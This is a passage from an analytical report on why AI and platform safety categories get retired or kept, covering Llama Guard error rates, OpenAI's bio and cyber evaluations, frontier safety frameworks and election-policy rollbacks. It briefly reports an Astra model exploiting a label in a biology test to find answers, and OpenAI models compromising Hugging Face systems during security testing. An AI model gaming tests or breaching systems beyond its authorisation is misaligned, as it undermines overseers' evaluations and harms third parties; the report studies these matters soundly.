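Scores also depend heavily on the test. In 2024, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of the violating English replies in Meta's test and wrongly flagged 4% of the safe ones. On a later internal Meta test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% and wrongly flagged 11%, according to NVIDIA, which distributes the model. NVIDIA also lists the differences from Llama Guard 3, which imply that the older model caught about 65% and wrongly flagged about 14% on this test, far worse than its 2024 results. Results vary even more on other organisations' tests. On one set of legal material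 in *Poly-Guard* (2025), the share of safe items wrongly flagged ranged from 0% for the first Llama Guard to 100% for Llama Guard 2.

A developer could properly measure a chatbot's accuracy on elections by compiling the official rules for one election and checking the chatbot's answers against them. The Brennan Center did something similar when it tested chatbots for inaccurate replies. But the developer would have to update the list of rules for each election and place, which takes much more work than writing a set of prompts once.

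### How false alarms outnumber real violations

Even a classifier that makes few mistakes can be wrong about most of what it flags if violations are rare. Take a million messages, of which 1 in 1,000 breaks an election rule, and a classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

1. There are 1,000 violations, and the classifier catches 900 of them.
2. The other 999,000 messages are fine, but the classifier flags 1% of them, or 9,990.
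3. It flags 10,890 messages in total, and 900 of those flags are correct, which is about 8%.

In general, if *p* is the share of messages that violate the rule, *r* is the share of violations caught and *f* is the share of acceptable messages wrongly flagged:

share of flags that are correct = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends strongly on *p*, as the same classifier shows at four levels of violation:

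| Violations | Correct flags per million messages | Wrong flags per million messages | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

Published test results are closest to the bottom row. In Meta's 2024 test of Llama Guard 3, about 95% of flags were correct, but the published rates imply that more than 40% of the test replies were violations. If 1 reply in 1,000 were a violation and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of flags would be correct. The share in actual use would probably be higher, because ordinary conversations about recipes or homework are easier to recognize as safe than the safe examples in a test.

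Human review is expensive at these rates. If a reviewer earns $20 an hour and spends two minutes on each flag, checking all 10,890 would take 363 hours and cost about $7,300, or roughly $8 for each violation found. When 1 message in 100 is a violation, the cost falls to $1.40 per violation. False claims about voting are probably most common just before an election, so a classifier that seems wasteful in March may be worthwhile by late October. A company that reviews its spending in a quiet year will see the category when its cost per violation is highest.

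If a company skipped the review and blocked every flagged message automatically, 11 out of 12 blocked messages would be acceptable. Most people who appealed would be right, and anyone who thought the company was suppressing political speech could cite thousands of real examples. A classifier's errors can therefore lead to political pressure on the company, and Meta's January 2025 complaint about mistaken removals shows that companies notice these errors too.

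Raising the score needed for a flag reduces false alarms but misses more violations. If 1 message in 1,000 were a violation, a stricter cut-off that wrongly flagged 0.1% of acceptable messages and caught 60% of violations would make about 38% of flags correct. The company would have about 1,600 flags to review instead of 10,890, but it would miss 400 violations instead of 100. The stricter cut-off would narrow the category in practice, although the written rule would stay the same.

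A milder response to a flag may be better than a stricter cut-off. If the chatbot only adds a link to the official election website, a false alarm barely inconveniences the user, so the company can accept many of them. The same response is much less useful for a category such as weapons, because the harmful part of the reply would still reach the user.

### When customers write the categories

Llama Guard's list is a default, so a developer can delete S13, rewrite its definition or use a different list. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on the first version, reports that the classifier, given OpenAI's categories without any training examples, did nearly as well as OpenAI's own moderation tool on OpenAI's data.

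Unusual categories work less well. The developer celmore25 wrote a policy for an imaginary bank chatbot that prohibited discussing politics or the bank's competitors. Llama Guard 2 judged a question about Goldman Sachs safe, with a score of only 0.020. Meta's representative raised the score to 0.148 by naming Goldman Sachs and other competitors in the policy, and to 0.202 by adding a note explaining why the message broke the rule. Both scores were still low, but the experiment suggests that a classifier does better when the policy contains the relevant facts. A developer could do the same for elections by putting current closing times in the policy, if somebody kept them up to date.

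OpenAI designed a newer pair of models, gpt-oss-safeguard, to apply policies that the developer supplies. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes them as "safety reasoning models", and anyone can download them. *CourtGuard* (2026) shows one such policy, adapted from MLCommons' categories. The policy prohibits instructions on voting procedures that don't recommend checking with an official or professional source. A disclaimer rule that MLCommons wrote for a benchmark is now used in a classifier, where it could flag accurate answers in real conversations.

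Customers have good reasons to want this control. A newspaper's chatbot may need to quote false claims about an election to correct them, while an election office may want a much stricter rule that covers its own county. Developers also want fewer unnecessary refusals. In Meta's tests, using Llama Guard 3 on both prompts and replies roughly doubled the rate at which Llama 3 refused harmless English requests. Meta published its results by category partly so that developers could decide which categories to switch off.

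The disadvantage of letting customers write their own policies is that thousands of them can each drop a category without outsiders noticing. When Meta changes the default list, researchers can compare the two versions, but a customer's own policy is usually private. A customer may also leave elections out without deciding to, because people writing a list from scratch tend to include the harms they already worry about. The default list therefore still matters, because developers who start from Llama Guard's categories have to remove elections deliberately.

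## Weapons, cyber and child-safety categories that stayed

Platforms, developers and benchmark makers all weakened categories that touch elections, but those cases alone cannot show why. If companies retire categories because they are hard to measure, for example, other hard-to-measure categories should have disappeared too. Over the same years, companies kept or tightened the categories for child sexual abuse material, chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks, so these three offer a comparison.

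### Child sexual abuse material

In the United States it is a federal crime to make, distribute or knowingly possess sexual images of children, and a first conviction for distributing them carries at least five years in prison. The Supreme Court decided in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the First Amendment does not protect such images. Section 230, which overrode one of California's deepfake laws, gives platforms no immunity from federal criminal law. So even if a platform deleted its own rule against this material, it still could not legally host it.

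A company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must also report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. Since 2024, platforms with at least 100 million monthly users have faced fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for each later one. But the law doesn't require companies to search for the material, and a company that never searched would have little to report. Most large platforms search anyway, so the legal duty is only part of the reason the category lasts.

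Much of this searching relies on image matching. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the best-known system, PhotoDNA, in 2009. It works roughly like this:

1. Analysts at an organisation such as NCMEC confirm that an image shows abuse.
2. Software reduces the image to a list of numbers, called a hash, that describes its pattern of light and dark.
3. A platform computes a hash for each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known images.
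4. If the difference is below a cut-off, the platform treats the upload as a match.

Suppose a known image has the hash 10, 52, 33, 80 (real hashes are much longer). A resized copy might produce 11, 52, 32, 80, which differs by a total of 2. An unrelated photo might produce 71, 5, 90, 14, which differs by 231. An analyst needs to judge each image only once, and the judgement stays correct, whereas a polling station's closing time can change before the next election.

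Image matching finds only catalogued images, so it misses new photographs and newly generated AI images. It also cannot judge text. Child exploitation was Llama Guard 3's weakest category in Meta's test, but Meta kept it in the next version.

The law is less settled when an image shows no real child. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography, and Congress responded with a narrower law against obscene images. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that the government could not prosecute a man merely for possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, and the government appealed. AI developers generally prohibit such images whether or not they are legal.

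Even rules in this category can fail in practice. xAI's rules prohibited sexualising children, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that over 11 days around New Year 2026, Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's usage policy already banned using Claude to make weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic announced an update that explicitly named high-yield explosives and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The general ban must have covered these, so the update made the rule clearer rather than much wider.

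The same update that tightened one category also dropped Anthropic's general ban on political campaigning, which users had said blocked legitimate work. Biologists may also complain when a filter blocks a harmless question, but they have reason to want a more precise rule, not permission to make weapons.

Developers also test models for this danger before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes four tests for the High threshold, which concerns help for novices. The tests cover laboratory work, including practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down.

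| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| 108 questions on errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| 60 questions on practical know-how | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Most of the thresholds are close to the 80th-percentile expert score. Astra refused some questions or gave deliberately incomplete answers, so OpenAI also calculated an upper limit by counting those replies as correct. On the 60 questions about know-how, this raised Astra's score from 38 to 54, above the threshold. Three of the four results were above their thresholds, so OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

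A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. Astra scored below the threshold on each of OpenAI's four current tests for this level. But the tests are indirect. In one, the model predicts how mutations affect a human protein that is not itself a threat, and in another it predicts how a virus that infects bacteria evolves. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts about three of the four thresholds and still called them difficult to set.

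These tests are arguably as far from a real attack as the MakeMeSay codeword game is from a stolen election. But OpenAI removed the persuasion category when it had doubts about the tests, whereas it changes a biology test when it finds a fault. It is retiring two older biology tests for the Critical level. In one, the model had to find proteins that would bind to a target, and some versions of Astra worked out from a label in the test's software that each set contained only one correct answer. The other compared the model's designs with another model's predictions rather than with laboratory results.

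### Cyberattacks and the rewrite of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI has tracked cybersecurity since its first framework in 2023. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then unreleased. It had rated earlier models no higher than High.

A model becomes Critical in this category if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also becomes Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

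OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September, that Astra was its first Critical model. The evidence was more direct than in biology, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Astra attacked a widely used browser while experts supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It then needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

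The rating still required judgement. OpenAI reports that when Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra, it solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set but none of the seven hardest, and made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical also requires success against "many" systems but gives no number.

If a model is Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. AI Lab Watch pointed out that OpenAI had not specified any in 2025, but OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

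OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a slowdown "as required by" the framework, although the framework says "halt". OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, and released Astra on 3 September under the existing framework.

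Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on whether the controls it introduced in August count as specifying the Critical standard, and on when the rule took effect. OpenAI suspected that the model was Critical more than three weeks before it said so definitely. Either way, the category delayed the company's most capable model.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. It cited Astra and an incident in which other OpenAI models compromised systems at Hugging Face during security tests. It wanted an approach that covered training as well as deployment and suited more capable models. It did not say which categories it would keep.

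The new version does not seem to have come out. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no revised framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. The Tracked Categories therefore appear to be the same as in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Accounts differ on who applies them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

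### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

A category can keep its name and definition while the company promises to do less about it. OpenAI added a clause to its framework in April 2025 that allows this. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may make the adjustment only if it:

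- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve less when a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20%. Most criminals will use the rival's model, so OpenAI prevents few attacks by staying at 95%. The clause would let OpenAI go down to, say, 30% if it could show that doing so would hardly change the overall risk.

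Google DeepMind's framework allows similar reasoning, with the same risk of a race to the bottom. OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent such a race, and it does stop OpenAI from matching the least careful developer. But it doesn't require OpenAI to be more careful by any minimum amount, and the first condition offers little extra protection, because any one developer's change may add little risk by itself.

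OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under this clause. However, it can take rivals into account without using the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to make a public acknowledgment only when it uses the clause, so outsiders might not learn how much a rival's carelessness affected an ordinary decision.

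### Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, to its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the policy had committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a more capable model. From October 2024, however, a footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards.

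Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still expects to delay a dangerous model if it has a significant lead over competitors, but makes no such promise if they are close behind. Anthropic also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public roadmap of safety goals. Chemical and biological weapons remained in the policy, so someone who compared only the lists of dangers would not notice that the promise to pause was gone.

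Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added in its announcement that capability tests had often given ambiguous results, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not implement some of the strongest security measures alone.

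The argument about competition is strongest when a pause would only change which company is ahead, and weaker when the pause would persuade a government to act or pressure rivals to follow. Anthropic's early commitments may have had this kind of influence, since other developers published similar frameworks soon afterwards.

Critics object that the commitment was made for exactly this situation. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to stop matters most when there is strong pressure to continue. Chris Painter of METR understood the reasons for the change but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

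Conditional promises also create a coordination problem. If three developers each promise to pause only when the other two do, all three can keep their promises without pausing. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry would solve this if a government made them binding. Until then, the policy relies more on public reporting and less on a limit the company has promised not to exceed.

### What the lasting categories have in common

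The weapons, cyber and child-safety categories mostly share four features: legal backing, broad political agreement, a fairly clear test and severe harm. However, none of the categories fully has all four.

| Category | Legal backing | Political agreement | Clarity of the test | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Strong for images of real children, less settled for synthetic ones | Almost complete on the ban, but not on how to search private files | High for known images, lower for new images and text | Grave for each child |
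| Chemical and biological weapons | Making them is a crime; developers' duties are newer and more general | Strong | Mostly indirect | Potentially thousands or millions of deaths |
| Cyberattacks | Unauthorised hacking is a crime; developers' duties are newer and more general | Strong on attacks, weaker on who should have the tools | High for a single exploit, lower for the Critical threshold | Often economic, potentially catastrophic |

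Legal backing is weakest for the duties of AI developers. California's law and the EU code make large developers assess and report on weapons and cyber risks, but largely let the companies choose the thresholds. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for governments to "enact safety and security requirements" for developers, which suggests that the company considers existing law incomplete. OpenAI could therefore weaken many of its cyber safeguards without breaking the law, if it disclosed the change properly.

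Weapons and cyberattacks remained priorities when the American and British governments narrowed the work of their AI institutes, because political agreement about them was strong enough. Disagreements in these categories are mostly about how to respond. In 2021, for example, Apple planned to check users' photos against known child abuse images before they reached its cloud storage. It abandoned the plan after privacy advocates objected, though none of them wanted to legalise the images. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same skills, so companies restrict who can use the most capable models instead of banning the work.

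Image matching has lasted partly because it has a clear test. OpenAI kept its biological category at the Critical level even though the tests there are indirect and the thresholds provisional, so severity is a better explanation in that case. Severity is a weaker explanation for child sexual abuse material, which would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but is probably the most secure of the three categories.

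## Which pressures best explain the retirements

Political pressure best explains what Meta and YouTube did in 2025, but it explains little of what AI developers and benchmark makers did. Measurement difficulty ranks second because it fits two cases that politics doesn't. Legal exposure mostly explains the cases where a rule survived, and cost explains limited enforcement better than it explains rule changes. This ranking rests on eight cases, and one could reasonably swap measurement difficulty and legal exposure.

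In the table, "strong" means that a direct record or a comparison between countries supports the driver over the others. "Some" means the evidence is circumstantial, and "weak" means the driver is possible but has little evidence behind it. The start date for Twitter's COVID-19 rule is the month the company announced labels for misleading claims, according to *All Change, No Fix* (2021), a count of platform policy changes by the campaign group Decode Democracy.

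| Category | Added | Retired | Lifespan | Form | Stated reason | Politics | Cost | Law | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: misleading claims about COVID-19 | May 2020 | Nov 2022 | 30 months | Non-enforcement | None in the notice | Weak | Some | Weak | Weak |
| YouTube: fraud claims about the 2020 US election | Dec 2020 | Jun 2023 | 30 months | Narrowing | Limited speech without reducing harm much | Some | Some | Weak | Weak |
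| MLCommons: elections as a separate hazard | Apr 2024 | Dec 2024 | 8 months | Merging | None found | Weak | Weak | Weak | Some |
| Meta: professional fact-checking in the US | 2016 | Jan 2025 | About 8 years | Demotion | Free expression; biased fact-checkers | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| OpenAI: persuasion | Dec 2023 | Apr 2025 | 16 months | Relocation | Did not fit the new criteria | Weak | Weak | Weak | Some |
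| California: election deepfakes | Sep 2024 | Aug 2025 | 11 months | Deletion by a court | Section 230; First Amendment | Weak | Weak | Strong | Some |
| YouTube: fraud claims about past elections abroad | By Jun 2023 | By Aug 2025 | Unknown | Deletion | None found | Some | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Anthropic: campaigning and lobbying | By Jun 2024 | Sep 2025 | At least 15 months | Narrowing | Blocked legitimate work | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

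The clearest political case would be the White House's order to remove misinformation from NIST's framework, but it is not in the table because NIST has not finished carrying it out.

None of the eight retirements fell in the six months before an American general election. If the dates were random, that would happen about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that companies avoid dropping rules when reporters are paying attention. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a dated list that the University of Pittsburgh maintains, includes at least one counterexample. In August 2024, Meta stopped temporarily demoting posts that were waiting for a fact-check.

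### Political pressure and the previous administration

The best evidence for political pressure is the difference between countries. Meta ended professional fact-checking only in the United States, and X kept its option for reporting political misinformation in the EU after removing it in Australia. The pattern has exceptions, since YouTube had also dropped Germany from its rule on past elections by August 2025.

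The retreat began before Trump returned to office in 2025, so companies were not simply doing what the White House wanted. In January 2022, Twitter stopped acting on claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election. Democrats then held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and Musk did not yet own the company. Pitt Cyber also reports that in November 2022 Meta began allowing advertisements that called the 2020 election stolen. Meta then restored Trump's accounts in January 2023 and let users opt out of fact-checking that September.

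A looser version of the political explanation is that companies respond to whoever might hurt them next. This fits YouTube's decision in June 2023, since Republicans had won the House in November 2022 and could issue subpoenas from January 2023, but it doesn't fit Twitter's decision in January 2022. It is also too easy to defend, because some hostile party is nearly always about to gain power somewhere.

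These arguments depend on exact dates. In *Tracking Social Media Platforms’ Fluctuating Approaches to US Elections*, Silva and Schwanke (2024) date YouTube's reversal to June 2022, a year too early, although their own tracker has the right date. If the reversal had happened in June 2022, the political explanation would look much weaker, because Jim Jordan could not have subpoenaed anyone then.

Fading pressure may explain Twitter's decision better than new pressure does. Many of these categories arose from political alarm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the sense of a misinformation crisis first spiked after the Brexit referendum and Trump's election in 2016. By January 2022, a year had passed since the attack on the Capitol, and Twitter may have felt less need for the rule. Fading pressure doesn't explain Meta's decision in January 2025, when the incoming president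 had threatened its chief executive with prison.

Companies may also have copied each other, because the first to drop a rule probably takes most of the criticism. Nora Benavidez of the campaign group Free Press told AFP in 2023 that Musk's control of Twitter had "helped usher in a new era of recklessness" among large platforms, as NDTV reported. Meta and YouTube loosened their rules after Twitter did, but that order of events is the only evidence of copying.

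Almost no evidence supports the political explanation for the AI cases. No official is known to have asked OpenAI, Anthropic or MLCommons for the changes they made.

### Were the savings large enough to matter?

Meta saved very little relative to its revenue by ending fact-checking in the US, and X saved almost nothing by removing a menu option. Keeping the text of a rule costs nothing, so retiring a rule saves money only if the company spends less on people to apply it.

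In June 2023, according to Pitt Cyber's summaries, a Senate committee reported that Meta had laid off 80% of its election staff and that layoffs at YouTube had left one person in charge of misinformation policy worldwide. YouTube dropped the American part of its fraud rule the same month. A company with hardly anyone left to apply a complicated rule has a reason to shorten it, so cost is rated "some" in that row of the table.

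Microsoft and Amazon were also cutting staff, as KEYT noted in its report on a letter from worried lawmakers, and Zuckerberg told employees in March 2023 that he wanted "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles". Such cuts would hurt every category that needs human reviewers, yet companies kept many of those categories. Cost therefore explains why enforcement weakened generally, but not why companies removed election rules specifically from the policy text.

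In August 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin and 18 other Democrats asked Meta how its staffing and budget for election integrity compared with 2020 and 2024 (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards*, 2026). A full answer would test the cost explanation better than any figure now public.

### Legal exposure pushes both ways

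Platforms could have faced lawsuits under California's AB 2655 for leaving deepfakes up, and could face them under the Federal Trade Commission's theory for removing posts that their policies seemed to allow. Legal risk alone therefore does not determine whether a company adds categories to its list or removes them.

Law has preserved or restored categories more often than it has ended them. European rules are probably why X's users there kept their reporting option, and OpenAI returned manipulation to one of its lists because of the EU code. Of the eight retirements, only the California one was clearly caused by law, and in that case the court struck down a duty that the state had imposed on others.

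Privacy policies offer a longer record of how companies respond to regulation. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier research on websites' policies. Amos and colleagues assembled a million documents and found that privacy policies had doubled in length and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had significantly affected how they changed. Another team found that the proportion of vague statements had grown over time. Regulation didn't necessarily cause the vagueness, but the two also appear together in OpenAI's framework of May 2026, which names manipulation without setting a threshold for it.

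### Why some poorly measured categories stayed

Measurement difficulty is the most likely reason that MLCommons merged its elections hazard and part of the reason that OpenAI stopped rating persuasion. It also seems at first to explain what the platforms did, because the rules they kept are mostly easy to apply. Meta, for example, still prohibits false information about when and where elections are held and who may vote, according to *Social Media Policies*, a guide from the election protection group States United.

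However, the rules that are easy to apply also lack powerful opponents, so their survival is equally good evidence for measurement difficulty and for opposition as the explanation. Cases where the two predict different outcomes are more informative. YouTube dropped its rule on the 2020 election although the courts had given reviewers a firm basis for applying it, and OpenAI kept its biology category although the tests are indirect. Opposition predicts both outcomes better than measurement difficulty does, though the size of the possible harm probably also protected the biology category. Neither explanation predicts that YouTube would keep its rule on postal voting, which is both contested and hard to apply. Measurement difficulty may be enough to end a category when the expected harm is modest. Otherwise, it mostly gives companies a respectable reason for changes they want for other purposes.

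### Perhaps some of the rules deserved to go

A fifth explanation is that the rule did not work or suppressed legitimate speech. This best explains why Anthropic dropped its ban on campaigning, and it is why every driver in that row of the table is weak.

Doubts about the platforms' rules were also genuine, and they predated YouTube's policy change. In September 2022, nine months before the change, Michigan Public (2022) reported that researchers considered the evidence on such interventions mixed. The idea that YouTube's rule achieved little therefore already had some support, but YouTube never published any evidence for it.

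Some evidence about Meta points the other way. In early 2025 the company switched off automated systems that limited the spread of hoaxes. Internal documents had rated those systems more than 90% effective, according to Futurism's summary of a Platformer report. Meta's policy chief complained that the company's systems had demoted "too much content" that they only predicted might break the rules. Both statements can be true, since a system could stop 90 of 100 hoaxes from going viral and also bury 500 harmless posts. Anyone deciding whether to keep such a system would need both numbers.

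One failed response does not justify giving up the whole category. Tech Policy Press reported that when researchers simulated several interventions, early ones worked best and reducing a post's visibility did comparatively well. The people most likely to believe a false story tended to see it within six hours of its first appearance on Twitter. A label added after two days would do little for them, but demoting the post within the first hour might help. Meta was removing most such demotions as it ended professional fact-checking in the United States.

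### What larger counts of policy changes add

Several researchers have counted or catalogued policy changes systematically. Their work puts the eight cases in proportion, though it mostly can't assign causes.

Decode Democracy found at least 321 policy changes at nine platforms between August 2019 and January 2021. Of these, 123 concerned civic integrity, which includes voter fraud claims and political advertising. Google, Facebook and Twitter made 70% of all the changes. Facebook made 27 of its 33 civic integrity changes after the Iowa caucuses opened the 2020 presidential race. The group concluded that platforms "invariably" reacted to crises and public pressure. That claim is too strong, because the group was campaigning for regulation and could not know what the companies would have done if nobody had complained. Its total also mixes new rules with abandoned ones. For example, Facebook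 banned advertisements for hand sanitiser in March 2020 and lifted the ban in August.

Silva and Schwanke's tracker covers six platforms from 2016 onward. They describe how the platforms first reacted to problems, began anticipating them around the 2020 election, and then went back to doing less. They rely mostly on the companies' own announcements and leave out changes that a company never acknowledged, so quiet retirements are probably under-represented.

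*The Emergence of Misinformation in Platform Governance* (Katzenbach, Dergacheva et al., 2026) covers the longest period. It traces terms related to misinformation through the policies of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and TikTok from each platform's founding until 2023. Early policies mostly passed responsibility to users, later ones focused on spam and scams, and misinformation became a political matter only in the late 2010s. The paper links these changes to public concern, politics, business models and particular events such as elections and COVID-19. These include most of the drivers considered here, which suggests that no single driver may be enough to explain the retirements.

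Comparable work on AI companies is narrower. It includes Zhu's comparison of frontier safety frameworks and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), which used archived pages and change logs to identify 205 AI-related changes in 48 vendors' policies on how outsiders can report security flaws. The count does not cover election categories, but the same method would work on usage policies.

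### Why the cases give no retirement rate

The eight cases are in the table because they were retired. Nobody has counted the total number of categories, so the retirement rate is unknown. It would be 20% if there were 40 categories and 1% if there were 800.

The lifespans in the table are misleading for a related reason. They cover only retired categories, so their average would leave out every rule still in force, including some that are much older, and would probably understate how long rules last.

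A researcher could calculate a retirement rate by listing every category in force on a starting date and following each one until it was retired or the study ended. If 200 categories over five years produced 20 retirements, the rate would be about two per 100 categories per year. The raw material is available in the Platform Governance Archive, which has grown to 79 policies from 18 platforms, according to HIIG, the German research institute that started it. The researcher would still have to read each change and decide whether it weakened a category, which is slow and open to dispute.

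The causes also overlap too much to separate using only eight cases. In January 2025, for example, a hostile president was about to take office, Meta had a real problem with mistaken removals, and X had already tried a cheaper system. The cases aren't independent either, since two of them are parts of one YouTube rule.

### A test under the new Congress

The 2026 midterms are a chance to make a prediction before the event. On 20 October, two weeks before the vote, senior Democrats warned technology companies about "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). They wanted platforms and AI developers to do more against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Senators Alex Padilla and Mark Warner and Representatives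 Jim Himes and Joseph Morelle urged the companies to "enhance--not reduce" their efforts. The next day Warner told reporters about a "fairly testy letter" to 25 companies, probably the one containing this warning, and said they had "hugely failed" to keep their promise to remove or label AI fakes (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*).

Two weeks later their party won both the House and the Senate (Hendrix, 2026, *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*). It will gain subpoena power when it takes control on 3 January 2027.

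If political pressure drives the lists, at least one large platform should restore an election category it had dropped, or something close to it, by the end of 2027. The obvious candidates are YouTube's rule on past elections, Meta's professional fact-checking in the United States and X's option for reporting political misinformation. A rule that reappeared in the summer of 2028 might only be one of the measures companies add before every general election. The change should count as evidence of political pressure only if no new law requires it and no new evidence about the harm has emerged.

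A rule on how chatbots answer voters' questions would be a poor candidate for retirement, because both parties want one. Republican congressman Mike Lawler's office published a letter to the administration complaining that AI models gave voters inaccurate, incomplete or biased answers (Rep. Lawler's office).

There are reasons to expect that platforms won't restore what they retired. Democrats also controlled the Senate in 2023 and 2024, when lawmakers sent similar letters. One letter, published by Sen. Warren's office (2024), went to the heads of eight platforms in September 2024. Less than four months later, Meta announced it would end its fact-checking in the United States. Trump remains president until January 2029, and the Federal Trade Commission still answers to him, so a platform that restored a rule to please Congress would risk angering the White House.

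The new majority may also have other priorities. *The AI Election* (2026), an analysis by the campaign group Tech Oversight, counted 136 races in which Democratic advertisements attacked the technology industry, most often over living costs, data centres and corruption. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts the investigations that lawmakers have promised into ten subjects, one of which covers platforms, elections and privacy together. In late November, most of the attention was on the chipmaker Nvidia.

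A restored rule would therefore be fairly good evidence for the political explanation, while the absence of one would be weaker evidence against it. The absence would be stronger evidence if no rule were restored even after committees held hearings on election rules and demanded documents in 2027.

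## What makes a specification for AI behaviour last

Most of the rules discussed so far apply to users who post, customers who build on a model, or staff who test it before release. A behaviour specification describes how the model itself should act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published one and can rewrite it, so the pressures that ended election rules could also change how models behave.

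### How a specification gets into a model

A chatbot usually doesn't consult its specification while it answers. The document affects the model earlier, during training, in roughly four steps:

1. People or other models write sample conversations in which the assistant follows the specification.
2. The new model answers many requests, often several times each.
3. A grader, usually another model, ranks the answers by how well they fit the specification.
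4. Training makes answers like the top-ranked ones more likely.

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training data and to rank responses. The model also criticises and revises its own answers using the same principles (Fortune, 2026).

Editing a specification doesn't change a model that has finished training. If a developer deletes a rule in May, a model released in April will keep following it unless the developer decides to train that model further or give it new hidden instructions. Otherwise, the first model without the rule will be one trained after May.

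OpenAI tries to write its Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). When it rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026, it said its models did not yet fully reflect the new text, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which version OpenAI used to train a given model.

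### What each company treats as fixed

OpenAI divides its Model Spec into hard rules and defaults. Users and developers can override defaults, such as the model's tone, but not the hard rules, which mostly prohibit help with catastrophic harm, physical injury or crime. OpenAI itself can still change the hard rules. Anyone at the company can propose a change to any part of the Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. One goal of the October 2025 version is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm" (OpenAI, 2025), so bad publicity counts as a legitimate reason to revise a rule.

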